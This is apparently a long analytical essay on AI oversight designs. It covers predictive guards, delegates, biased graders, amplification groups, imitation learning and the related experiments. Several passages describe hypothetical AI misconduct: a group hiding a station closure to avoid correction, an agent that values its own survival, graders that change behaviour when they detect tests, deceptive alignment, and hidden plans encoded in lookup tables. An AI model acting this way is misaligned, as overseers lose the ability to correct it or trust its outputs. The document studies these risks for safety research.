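The paper compares using a Predictor behind the guard with withholding every answer. It calls the Predictor dangerous if using it would increase the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a limit that people set for the system as a whole. It then sorts all possible Predictors into bands according to how far their answers are, overall, from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. Let C be the most that training can multiply that fraction within a band. Then

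probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training makes them at most 1,000 times more common, the chance that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The paper acknowledges that its short proof is just algebra once one grants that C is limited. The assumption that both numbers are small needs defending.

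Their case for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine the Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical turns in each user's conversations. The Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

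This is meant only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence would be a poor assumption for the same reason that voting among copies of H fails. A single false belief, such as that slow persuasion does no harm, would make a Predictor misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of Predictors held that belief, R would be at least 1%, and the bound would guarantee very little.

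The paper doesn't try to rule out false beliefs of this kind that might come from poor data. It measures safety against the best prediction from the available data, so even an ideal Predictor could miss the danger if the data contain too little about slow persuasion. The paper also sets aside honest, uncoordinated mistakes. It claims only that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that misleads its guard in an organised way when the data point to the danger.

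The case for a small C is that nothing in training directly selects for dangerous Predictors. That seems right, unlike with training on human approval, where pleasing answers earn more reward than unwelcome true ones. But training also changes a network in many unintended ways, some of which could make coordinated errors more common. Nobody can compute C or R in practice. One suggested test is to train many Predictors from different starting points and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't establish it.

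The paper reports no experiments, but LawZero should soon have more resources to run some. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* describes funding, in Canadian dollars, for more researchers and the computing power LawZero needs to work at scale.

### Would an agent do the job better?

Even a safe predictor is of little use as an overseer if agents are much better at overseeing. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that agents have an advantage over tools both in the market and in intelligence.

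Agents have a market advantage over tools because people want things done. Someone who asks for directions wants to get to the destination. Keeping a person in the process also limits its speed. If the human supervising a trading program accounts for half the time each decision takes, no improvement to the program can more than double the overall speed. People may also eventually stop adding anything. Gwern writes that from around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games of "advanced chess", in which a human and a program play as a team. Some of these mistakes were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

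The chess example supports replacing a human overseer with a machine, but it doesn't favour an agent over a predictor. An overseer only has to make judgments, so it doesn't need to be able to carry out plans. The point about speed applies to any overseer that has to approve each action. If a guard as capable as the agent takes as long to assess an action as the agent took to choose it, a company that removes the guard doubles its speed. Some companies will be tempted to do this. Giving the guard goals wouldn't solve the problem, but a faster guard or a law that requires one would.

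Gwern's argument about intelligence is harder to answer, because it concerns accuracy, which an overseer does need. He points out that learning and reasoning involve choosing which data to study, which part of an input to look at, how long to think, and when to run an experiment. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the result is clear may need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial needs. An experiment that shifts effort to whatever is proving hard to measure can gain 50% or more over one that divides effort evenly. On this view, a system that can't make such choices will be worse at judging as well as at acting.

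If a predictor receives only the opening summary of the water company's report, it can estimate how often claims like those in the summary turn out to be true. But it can't find the footnote about East Hill unless something decides that pages 212 to 215 are worth reading.

He also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so it can match the tool provided it can learn when acting doesn't help. This is sound as a claim about capability, but an overseer also has to be trustworthy, and an agent's ability to behave like an honest predictor is no reason to think that it will.

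The best reply to the argument from intelligence is that a system can choose what to compute without pursuing outcomes in the world. The Explainer does this when it selects which statements to consider, and the Predictor can then judge them. If the system needs to search a document or use a tool, LawZero would have separate code do it, using criteria that people can inspect, and the guard would check the result. On this account, safety depends on whether training rewards choices for making an answer more accurate on fixed data or for changing what happens after somebody uses the answer.

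Gwern might object to this boundary, since he sees no sharp line between an algorithm and its surroundings. He is right that a search can affect the world. If the guard asks the pump operators for a new measurement, they learn that the pumps are under scrutiny. But the overseer can make many useful choices, such as which page to open, with almost no such effect, and for those the boundary seems good enough.

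A learner that could run experiments and adjust to the results as it went would probably learn faster than one whose developers add new observations between training runs. LawZero's design gives up some of that speed for safety, and the loss may grow in fast-changing fields such as computer security, where yesterday's data are of little use for predicting today's attacks. The formal argument doesn't establish how much accuracy the Predictor would lose, which has to be tested empirically.

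### A delegate with borrowed goals

Jaan Tallinn, a longtime funder of work on AI risk, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo have described an option between a tool and a fully autonomous agent, which they call a *delegate*. A delegate can make plans and act on its own judgment, but only to carry out a task that somebody has given it. It has no other goals and is idle when it has no task.

As an overseer, a delegate could accept the instruction "find out whether the report supports the claim" and decide for itself to look for footnotes. It wouldn't try to get the company to publish better reports or to secure the next checking job for itself. Tallinn and Ngo accept that a delegate won't do useful things that nobody requested or stop its user from making a series of bad choices. They prefer this to an AI that acts on a theory of what its user would ideally want, because such an AI might decide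 that it knows better than the user and hide things from her.

The delegate keeps the flexibility that Gwern values, so it avoids much of the disadvantage of LawZero's approach. But it needs to understand how far a task extends, which is seldom written down. If the operators ask a delegate to "make sure the pumps are safe", it must judge whether that includes reading their private messages. That judgment requires the kind of tacit knowledge that Dai doubted a reduced overseer could keep.

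It is also hard to tell whether training has produced a delegate. Tallinn and Ngo imagine an AI that learns to follow instructions in a virtual world full of traps. It learns to avoid the traps, since an AI stuck in one can't finish its task. It might avoid them only for the sake of the task, or because it has come to value its own survival, and an AI with either motive would earn nearly the same reward. They suggest sometimes instructing the AI to walk into a trap and rewarding it for doing so. The equivalent for an overseer might be to ask it to help find evidence that developers should replace it.

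Nobody can anticipate every unwanted goal in this way, so Tallinn and Ngo want people to keep supervising delegates after release and to use the feedback in later training. This is reasonable for an assistant but awkward for an overseer. People wanted a machine overseer because they couldn't judge the work themselves, and this proposal requires them to judge the overseer.

### Using predictions to guard and to train

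Predictive guards much simpler than Scientist AI already exist for present AI agents. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a language-model agent handling an appeal to restore a video to an online platform. The agent had already planned to file a dispute when it consulted a guard called SafePred. The guard returned a risk score of 0.0, along with advice to find a safer next action. The agent took the score to mean that it had met all the conditions of its procedure, and filed the dispute.

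This is one case, so it can't show how often such errors happen, but the error is easy to recognise. A score of zero meant that the guard predicted no risk, and the agent read it as confirmation that the required steps were complete. A guard with no goals wouldn't prevent this, because the mistake was in how the agent used the forecast. LawZero's design is somewhat better protected, since its guard can stop an action outright, but a mistaken zero would still let the action through. *AI Safety* (2026) discusses an agent seeking to install a software patch, and proposes backing up the Predictor's forecast with other, partly independent checks.

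Overseeing a model is harder in amplification than in guarding because the model learns from the overseer's ratings. If the Predictor gives those ratings, the model is rewarded for any dangerous output the Predictor misses, as it would be with a human rater. The Predictor would still have no goals, but training would push the model to exploit the Predictor's mistakes, and the 2026 argument doesn't cover hostile inputs. A Predictor that worked well as a guard could therefore be much less reliable as a source of rewards.

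### Is a biased grader pursuing a goal?

Developers who use a language model to grade other models may find that it favours answers from its own model family. This could be a sign that the grader is pursuing a goal of helping related models. The bias could also have a more ordinary cause, such as the grader scoring a familiar style too highly or making the same factual error as the model that wrote the answer.

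The 2025 paper on Scientist AI calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. Bengio and colleagues say that a classifier which learns only to fit the data has no goal, but one that artificially gives one class twice the weight of another has a preference. This criterion seems too broad for graders. A fixed lean towards certain answers is a preference only in a thin sense, and the description "it adds a point for this style" would predict the grader's behaviour as well as any account of its goals.

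A better test swaps the consequences, as in the number line example. Suppose testers collect 1,000 pairs of answers that independent checks have found equally good, with one answer in each pair from the grader's own family. An unbiased grader should pick its own family's answer about 500 times, and chance alone would rarely take the count outside 470 to 530. This grader picks it 600 times. The testers then repeat the test, but first tell the grader that the family with more wins will be withdrawn from use.

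If the grader again picks its own family 600 times, it is probably making an error, because it favours those answers even when that would harm its family. If the figure drops to 400, its choices depend on their consequences, and describing it as an agent starts to be useful. Rewriting all the answers in one neutral style would help to distinguish the possible errors, because a bias towards style should mostly disappear while a shared false belief should remain.

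The swap gives stronger evidence when the figure changes than when it doesn't, because a grader with a goal might not believe the testers, or might recognise the test and behave as an unbiased grader would. The 2026 paper cites several studies in which models noticed they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour.

A grader may favour answers from its own model family because it misjudges style or because it wants that family to win. At first, both biases have much the same effect on a model that learns from the grader, which gets more reward for imitating the grader's family and drifts in that direction. If developers subtract a point for the favoured style, a bias that comes from misjudging style should shrink. But a grader that wanted its family to win could make up the difference elsewhere, perhaps by finding more faults in answers from other families.

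## Whether a system made of tool-like parts can still act as an agent

Even if every overseer were a checked table with no aims of its own, people would be relying on a large system that consults the table many times. If the whole system can still act as an agent, turning each overseer into a tool doesn't settle whether it is safe. Nobody in this debate claims that harmless parts guarantee a harmless whole. The main views first disagree about whether people can recognise and avoid the combinations that go wrong.

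### Two harmless questions that make a goal

Christiano's example is the split that Saunders warned about, in which a group asks "What does the user want?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?" Christiano says a group that works this way has become incorrigible by accident, even though a helpful assistant might ask either question. He later added that asking for the best behaviour under a set of values would never be robustly corrigible, even with a very good model of the user and only mild optimisation.

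Suppose the manager of the water company asks what to do about East Hill station. The group thinks she probably wants low costs but may care more about a reliable supply. Closing the station is worth 10 points if she wants low costs and −30 if she wants reliability, and leaving it open is worth 0. Asking her first costs 1 point for the delay. What the group does depends on how it treats its description of her values, {V}:

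| What the group takes {V} to be | Close now | Ask first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her values: low costs | 10 | 9 | Close |
| Her values: a fixed blend, 80% low costs and 20% reliability | 2 | 1 | Close |
| A guess: 80% likely that she wants low costs | 2 | 7 | Ask |
| A guess: 99% likely that she wants low costs | 9.6 | 8.9 | Close |

If the group optimises only for low costs, asking the manager wastes time. The group also has a reason to avoid correction. Reopening the station would lose 10 points by the group's scoring, so if the manager would reopen it once she noticed, hiding the closure is worth almost 10 points. The plan can come to include hiding it even if no overseer wants power or dislikes the manager.

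Adding uncertainty isn't enough. A group that treats 80% and 20% as fixed weights will still close the station, because nothing the manager says could change those weights. Christiano's recommended rewording presents {V} as a best guess at what the user values, so her answer counts as evidence. Asking her then scores 7 points, compared with 2 for closing the station.

But this works only while the group is unsure. Once it is more than about 97% confident that she wants low costs, closing without asking scores higher again. A group that has read years of her email might become that confident and still be wrong. Christiano's rule against any step that would stop the user from intervening still applies then, so most of the protection seems to come from that rule. He wasn't sure overseers could follow it through all of the group's optimisation, though it looked doable to him, and he expected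 a group that did so to need a bigger tree to perform as well.

Wei Dai doubted that such a careful group could keep up with its rivals. In his example, he plays chess against a superhuman AI and can see that it is getting better positions, but he can match it only by handing every move to an AI that optimises directly for winning. If business or politics is like this, a user may have to either give up control or lose.

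Another difficulty with reducing the overseer to a table is that the same entry can serve very different purposes, because pointers in meta-execution hide the data. "Which of [a] scores highest on [b]?" is harmless when [a] is a list of pump speeds and [b] is water pressure, but it is Christiano's bad question when [a] is a list of plans and [b] is a guess at the manager's values. The people checking the table would see the same text in both cases, so they would also have to check how the system combines its entries.

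Christiano accepts that avoiding this kind of accident takes more than sensible overseers. Someone alive today might avoid one if she were paranoid enough, but he is optimistic mainly because he expects researchers to develop a better theoretical understanding of incorrigibility.

### Patterns that spread through the group

A group could also become an agent without anybody asking a bad question. Overseers read each other's messages and repeat some of what they read. A phrase or an argument that prompts its readers to pass it on will become more common. If each round multiplies the frequency of one pattern by 1.1 and another by 0.9, after 50 rounds the first is 117 times as common as it was, and the second has fallen to about half a percent of its original level. Nothing in this process favours patterns that are true or useful to the user. Christiano worries that it could eventually favour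 patterns that work towards their own goals, in which case the group would contain an agent that nobody had deliberately introduced.

A system of overseers might still act as an agent even if each overseer only follows a fixed table. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Its rules fit in a table with 18 entries, yet enthusiasts have built patterns in it that copy themselves. An overseer's table would be fixed in the same way, but the messages passing between overseers would keep changing.

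Christiano thought developers could probably solve this problem by applying reliability and security amplification to groups as well as individuals. He also said the tools for analysing it were missing and that he found it complicated and confusing.

### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Yudkowsky summarized his objections in March 2018 in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which an English speaker in a closed room follows written rules to answer questions in Chinese without understanding the language. Yudkowsky points out that this person couldn't use the room to order the food he likes. In the same way, an overseer's good intentions can affect only what she understands.

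Christiano described people who work for a single day and pass around each other's phone numbers, with nobody seeing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". If good people operate the parts of a Turing machine, a simple device that can run any program, their goodness doesn't make the program good. Letting them break the rules when they see fit wouldn't help, because they can't tell what the program is doing.

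Ordinary programs can also do things together that none of them can do alone. Suppose one program can read a company's customer records but can't send anything, and another can send email but can't read the records. Neither can leak the records by itself, but together they can if the first saves its output where the second can read it. Some properties of the parts do carry over to the whole, such as being unable to send anything outside the company. If no program can do that, the whole system can't either. A safety argument for amplification needs a property that carries over in this way, and being aligned doesn't seem to be one.

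Christiano doesn't dispute this. He argues that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, and he wants to start with weak agents that do no problematic optimisation, combine them in a way that doesn't add any, and repeat. The absence of problematic optimisation is a better candidate for a property that survives combination, since developers would check for it at every step. But the two-question example shows how easily combining agents can introduce problematic optimisation, and nobody has a reliable test for it.

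Yudkowsky also asked how copies of an agent that each run for one day could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on fairly advanced calculus. Each copy starts with arithmetic and can understand algebra by the evening. He chose this method because he could think of no everyday metaphor that would explain it well enough for someone to build with it. He suspects the copies could succeed only by running a program they don't understand, and that their alignment then wouldn't extend to what the program does.

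Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to split up such tasks, and if so, he hoped for good demonstrations within a year or two. Two years later, a reader asked whether any had appeared. He said he thought not, and that progress had been much slower than he'd hoped. That leaves the challenge unanswered, although the delay is only weak evidence that people can't learn to split up these tasks.

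A large enough group might also run something like an evolutionary search for whatever its members approve of. Yudkowsky expects such a search to find outputs that manipulate them. Christiano accepted that this would put him "back to square one", and that amplification works only if a group can become more capable without unaligned optimisation. For cases where a group has to search through hypotheses it can't take apart, he argues that any hypothesis containing a hostile optimiser has to include reasoning about how to subvert the system, so the group could find the optimiser by examining that reasoning. This works only if the group can split up the job of understanding that reasoning, which Yudkowsky doubts.

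One commenter thought that overseers being aligned shows only that none of them is trying to sabotage the system. On this reading of Christiano, the rest of the safety comes from people having worked out in advance how overseers should act, in enough detail that a lookup table could do it. Another commenter objected that this moves the problem to the strategy for combining the parts, which seemed just as hard. The difficulty does seem to end up there, but this may still be progress, because people can study a written strategy before they use it, unlike an overseer's tacit judgment.

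### Agents made of agents

Companies can do things that no employee could do alone. A commenter on Yudkowsky's objections thought companies were only moderately misaligned because their executives have a rough idea of the whole picture. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit wants a general theory of such cases. In *Hierarchical Agency*, he calls the whole a superagent and its members subagents. He says he has no satisfactory account of what distinguishes a real superagent from a lot of agents in the same place. His working test is to apply Dennett's intentional stance to the group. By this test, a company is usually a superagent, but a crowd in a shopping mall isn't.

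The test also applies to groups of overseers. Suppose a group tries to close East Hill through the control system and finds that an operator has locked it. The group then issues a maintenance order, and when that fails, it drafts a letter to the regulator. We can predict this behaviour far better by assuming the group is trying to close the station than by looking at any single entry in the table. The group would be an agent, even if each of its overseers only returned a fixed response to a few words.

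Kulveit is mainly interested in systems where both layers are agents, so his work fits a tree of human overseers better than a tree of tables. He wants mathematics that uses the same kind of object at every level. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract wouldn't meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. He also wants the theory to describe conflicts between layers, such as a superagent that gains agency at its subagents' expense. In amplification, this might happen if a group began to send its overseers only the questions that never make them hesitate.

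No such theory exists yet, but a reviewer of Kulveit's post sketched a toy model of "collective intent". A decision counts as intended if some set of beliefs and some way of scoring the results would make it the single best choice. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. Both might toss because one wants the results to match, the other wants them to differ, and each expects the other to exploit a fixed choice. But no way of scoring the results makes two tosses the single best choice for the pair, because the average score of the four possible results can't be higher than the best of them. The players then have individual intent but no collective intent, whereas they would have collective intent if both chose heads.

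This example shows that the two levels can differ, but the model's standard for intent is too loose to help with tables. Under that standard, two tables that always return "heads" would also have collective intent, even though we can predict everything they do just by knowing that they always return "heads". The reviewer called the model extremely simplistic.

### Tables that serve the aims of whoever filled them in

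A table does nothing between lookups, but something had to work out its entries, and if an AI did, they may serve the AI's aims. Christiano has discussed *memoized* tables, which store the results of a computation to avoid running it again. A condition called ascription universality requires an overseer to know everything that such a table knows, which is easy. He thinks it is harder and more important to know everything that the process which produced the table knew.

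It seems that the maker of a lookup table could hide a purpose in entries that all pass inspection. Suppose a table has 100 million entries, each with two acceptable answers. Even if checkers read and approve every entry, the maker still has 100 million free choices, which can hold 12.5 megabytes of information, plenty of room for a program. The maker might pick the answers so that some unusual sequence of lookups adds up to a harmful plan. This would be very difficult, and may be impossible for some ways of combining entries, but checking the entries one at a time wouldn't reveal it.

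Yudkowsky calls the general problem "X-and-only-X". Developers can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to test whether the AI that wrote the program optimised it only for that. For example, the program might also use the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals.

The problem would affect any plan to have a more capable system write the table. Developers could reduce the maker's freedom with a rule for choosing between acceptable answers, such as always taking the first alphabetically. But they would need to know all the acceptable answers, which is realistic for "what is 7 plus 5?" and much less so for "what could this phrase refer to?"

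### Whether copying produces an agent

The distilled model has to reproduce in one quick step what the group worked out in many small steps. If the group only adds up columns of figures, the model can learn arithmetic without needing a goal. But Dai's doubt about copying a goal-directed person applies to the whole group if it behaves as though it is trying to close a station. The model may then have to do much the same goal-directed reasoning, in a network that nobody can check entry by entry.

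Copying people might avoid some of these dangers. Yudkowsky finds this the most interesting idea in Christiano's scheme, because an exact copy of a good person would have no hidden purposes that the person lacks. But he thinks exact copying would be extremely hard. Imitating the historical Go master Shūsaku so well that a scholar couldn't tell the difference is harder than beating him, so an AI able to copy people exactly would already be very powerful. Whether an inexact copy is safe depends on the kind of error. A copy of Christiano that was exactly like him but slightly less clever would probably be fine, but a copy that could merely pass for human in conversation might have any flaw that people can't detect.

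Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't plausible, and he doesn't rely on it. He wants a smarter overseer, with some insight into the model's reasoning, to catch unwanted side effects, and separate techniques to find the situations in which the model would behave worst. He wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

### Six arguments that imitation leads to catastrophe

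*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) takes a more optimistic view of imitation. It points out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and training discourages terrible imitations.

Cohen and Hutter then answer six opposing arguments, two from Yudkowsky and one each from Christiano, David Krueger, Gwern Branwen, and Hubinger and his colleagues. They note that Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct, and that Branwen considers his scenario only plausible enough to discuss.

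| Argument | How imitation could go wrong | Cohen and Hutter's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention director | Good prediction involves choosing what to think about. Whatever makes these choices has accuracy as its goal and would seize resources to achieve it. | Its choices have only ever affected a computation that ends with the prediction, so it has no reason to think that they affect the outside world. |
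| Cartesian demon | The predictor takes seriously the idea that distant intelligent beings are broadcasting its data and will insert well-timed errors. | A hypothesis that leaves out the beings and keeps the data is simpler. |
| Simplicity of optimality | "Achieve this goal optimally" is simpler than "achieve it as a human would", so the imitator learns to act optimally. | No human has ever taken over the world just to be sure of finishing a task, so the data rule this out. |
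| Character destiny | The imitator concludes that it is writing the story of an AI takeover and continues the story. | A human author couldn't write a plan that works in the real world, so an imitation of one wouldn't either. |
| Rational subroutine | Imitating human planning requires a planner, which would plan to take control. | The planner's output is only used to predict what a human would do, and nothing carries out the plan. |
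| Deceptive alignment | An agent inside the network imitates people during training to avoid being changed, and pursues its own goal later. | It has no reason to believe that it is in training, and training would wear it away. |

The answer on the Cartesian demon may be less certain than it looks. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, a former sceptic explains how they came to agree partly with Christiano.

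Deceptive alignment is probably the most serious of the six arguments, because a deceptive model would fit the training data as well as an honest one. Cohen and Hutter make two points against it. One is that the hidden agent wouldn't form the necessary beliefs. Training favours whatever improves the current prediction, so the agent doesn't need to believe that the world continues after the next adjustment to the network, or that its answers will affect anything later. This point seems fairly weak for a model that learns from human text, which describes in detail how people train and release such models. Cohen and Hutter would answer that knowing about the world is different from believing that one's own choices affect it. That is true, but a capable model might work out from what it knows that its choices have effects.

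Their other point is stronger because it doesn't depend on what the agent believes. Some part of the network must calculate what a human would do. During training, the hidden agent contributes only by approving that calculation every time, and a constant "yes" would work just as well. Training should therefore repurpose the parts of the network that make up the agent. They compare this to a network that learns to recognise both pictures and music. If developers stop training it on music, it gradually loses that ability as its parameters adapt to pictures.

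Still, training tends to leave a part that always outputs "yes" unchanged, since small changes to it often don't affect the network's output. The part might remain until training ended or its capacity was needed for something else. The planner would probably remain too, because the network needs one to imitate human planning. Cohen and Hutter admit that their answer isn't conclusive and that it depends on the network's architecture. Their argument is the stronger one for a system that only imitates people, but it doesn't establish how unlikely a deceptive imitator is.

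Their general argument from history also has a gap. One reader objected that nobody has data on what people would do if they suddenly had the power to dominate everyone else. He still thought imitation was probably safe, but only because he doubted it would give an AI such power.

Amplification widens this gap, because it aims to create more capable groups than any that have existed, and the distilled model copies the group. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) proved in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that if an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, there is a limit on how likely it can be with the imitator in charge. This is useful if the demonstrator is safe, but it offers no protection if the demonstrator is a group that would hide the closure of East Hill, because a faithful copy would hide it too.

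Developers also seldom train models only to imitate. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe all the leading language models of the time as agents that learned from rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from a base model that only predicts. Cohen and colleagues show that if the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person's behaviour, the penalty no longer reliably controls the agent.

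Such a penalty could fail because it depends on the logarithm of the probability the base model assigns to an action. Suppose the trusted person would take some harmful action only once in a trillion times. In an unfamiliar situation, a cautious predictor of her behaviour might assign that action a probability of one in a thousand, and the penalty would then be only a quarter of what it should be. Christiano's scheme also adds rewards to imitation, so even a perfect defence of pure imitation wouldn't fully cover it.

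## How little an overseer can see and still judge hard tasks

Dai and Saunders disagreed about how much an overseer loses when she sees only a few words at a time, but both wanted experiments. Researchers have since run quite a few, with overseers ranging from a short program to volunteers judging claims about film reviews. Evidence can probably settle this part of the dispute more easily than any other. But nearly all of the experiments measured whether a group got the right answer, while Dai worried mainly about whether the group would still be helpful.

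### An algorithm as overseer

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), an early test of amplification, used a hand-written program in place of the human, so the overseer was a tool from the start. The test used five kinds of puzzle, each with a set of facts, such as the links in a network or the rule for shuffling 64 items. The model in training, X, received all the facts. The program, H, had access only to the question, X's replies to its subquestions, and the individual facts it looked up.

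| Puzzle | What X had to work out | What H could look up | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffling | Where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles | Where one shuffle sends an item | 7,000 |
| Chained definitions | The value of a variable defined through others | One definition, or one value of a function | 6,000 |
| Finding a group's label | Which label belongs to an item's group | A random neighbour, an item's label, or whether two items are connected | 20,000 |
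| Shortest path | The distance between two points | A random neighbour, or whether one link exists | 24,000 |
| Pattern search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | The function's value for one input | 10,000 |

Suppose the question is where item 5 ends up after 13 shuffles. H asks X where item 5 goes after six shuffles. If X answers 40, H asks where item 40 goes after six more, then looks up where one last shuffle sends the result. X starts out answering at random, so at first H can correctly answer only questions it can settle by looking things up. X learns to copy those answers, which lets H answer slightly harder questions, and this repeats until H can answer questions about 13 shuffles.

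X learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers, though X needed about twice as much computation per question. The directly trained model needed tens of millions of correct answers. X's training called the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle, because a second model learned to predict the program's choices and took over most of its work.

A tool with a very narrow view can therefore train a model to solve problems that the tool couldn't solve directly. However, the researchers already knew how to split these puzzles, and everything H looked up was true, so none of it could mislead H. Christiano and his co-authors say the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks. EleutherAI's *Factored cognition* used splitting to help the language model GPT-3 do arithmetic that it couldn't otherwise do, and it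 has much the same limitation.

Only the overseer had a narrow view. X had access to everything, and Christiano and colleagues point out that it might solve a puzzle in a completely different way from the one H used to split it. They consider this an advantage because handling a problem as a whole is often more efficient. If X does this, though, checking H line by line wouldn't show how X gets its answers.

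### A judge that sees six pixels

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) tested debate with a judge that saw only four or six of an image's 784 pixels. The images were handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one had to name the right digit and the other a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small neural network, which chose between their answers using those pixels alone.

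| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change its answer | Debate, liar must commit to one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% correct | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% correct | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate figures show how often the honest player won. Some of the gain in the last column comes from the judge choosing between only two digits, while the judge working alone chose among ten. But the experimenters tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any worked.

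Making the liar commit to a digit helped the judge much more than showing extra pixels did. A liar that has said "8" must find pixels that look like an 8, while one that can switch from 3 to 8 halfway through only has to confuse the judge.

The lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, was particularly easy. Irving and his co-authors think this happened because players could reveal only pixels that contained ink. An honest player couldn't point to the blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke.

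Even this judge had too many possible inputs to check as a table. There are about 16 billion ways to choose four positions out of 784, before counting the possible shades of grey at each position.

### People who each see part of a problem

Ought tested similar limits on people. In the autumn of 2018 it ran a relay in which 103 programmers worked on mathematical puzzles that needed both insight and code. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the problem. *Solving math problems by relay* reports that players solved four of the 40 problems they started. Each problem would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes to solve alone.

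This wasn't a very demanding test of the claim that relays can work. The players put in 48 hours, or about seven turns per problem, and many problems had only a few turns. But the longest chain had 41 players and still failed. They made good progress, except that one line of code wrongly ruled out a digit, and none of the later players found the mistake in their ten minutes.

One participant remembered spending all ten minutes of a few turns just reading the problem and the earlier players' notes. He made the most progress when an earlier player had already split off a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which he could do without understanding the rest of the problem.

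The one-line bug is an example of a failure Ought had warned about in its taxonomy, where everyone's work looks sensible locally but nobody sees the whole. Ought suggested giving workers a command that turns the entire record of a computation into data, which they could send assistants to inspect. But it also noticed that a group can only use the command to find out why it reasons badly in pieces if it can already reason well about large computations that way.

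Players in the relay had little time but could look at anything. Ought (2020) restricted what people saw in an experiment on Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and those with quotations. A second expert added quotations against each step of the argument. Judges then estimated how likely a single step was to hold, without seeing the review or the other steps. The claim failed if any step looked weak.

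| What the judges had to go on | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Smaller claims and quotations, one step per judge | 91% | 42% | 69% |

These are the most favourable figures, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, separately for each row. The best rule for the last row relied on nearly the most sceptical judge for each step and accepted the step if that judge gave it at least 23%. With the median judge and a threshold of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%. At least four people judged every step, but they disagreed widely and tended to believe what they read, even when it was false. A majority vote would therefore have been a poor safeguard, even without a shared trap like the persuasive paragraph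 on page 214.

We can learn more about narrow views from the mistakes than from the averages. One false claim said that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", which is consistent with the claim. The whole review made clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence was scattered over perhaps 5,000 characters and wouldn't fit into a 200-character quotation. In another case, no single sentence showed that the reviewer admired the film.

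Ought examined the nine false claims that the method accepted under a looser rule than the one behind the table's last row. In eight, judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing. Critics could only reply with quotations, and no quotation can show what a review doesn't contain. The honest player in the digit game had the same trouble with blank pixels. The water company's report left out East Hill's electricity, and H learned of this only because the company had admitted it in a footnote.

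### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the outcome was predictable without the relay. In 2022 he argued that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people has already seen how badly humans divide intellectual work. He compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy. He said that most bureaucrats are decent people who want to help, but bureaucracies still do badly because it is hard to coordinate many people and to design how one person's work connects to another's.

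One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know what she wants. Wentworth expects an owner who is also a lawyer to end up with a much better contract than the two of them together. People have had centuries to solve this problem and a strong financial incentive to do so, but he sees no general solution. The example resembles Dai's argument about tacit knowledge, except that here the difficulty is getting all the relevant knowledge into one head, rather than either person having a narrow view.

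Wentworth presented all this as a deliberately one-sided rant and said his considered opinion was kinder. He accepts that some work splits well, including production lines and perhaps parts of mathematics. He objects that amplification needs nearly every problem to split, since one piece that doesn't can spoil the whole.

Christiano and his co-authors had used human organisations as evidence for the opposite view. Organisations often outperform individuals, and copies of one model shouldn't have the conflicting interests that get in the way of human teams. They also argued that a small gain is enough. If ten copies of a model working together do even 10% better than one, the next model has something to learn from. That's a good reply to the complaint that splitting work is inefficient, but it doesn't help with work that gets worse when people split it.

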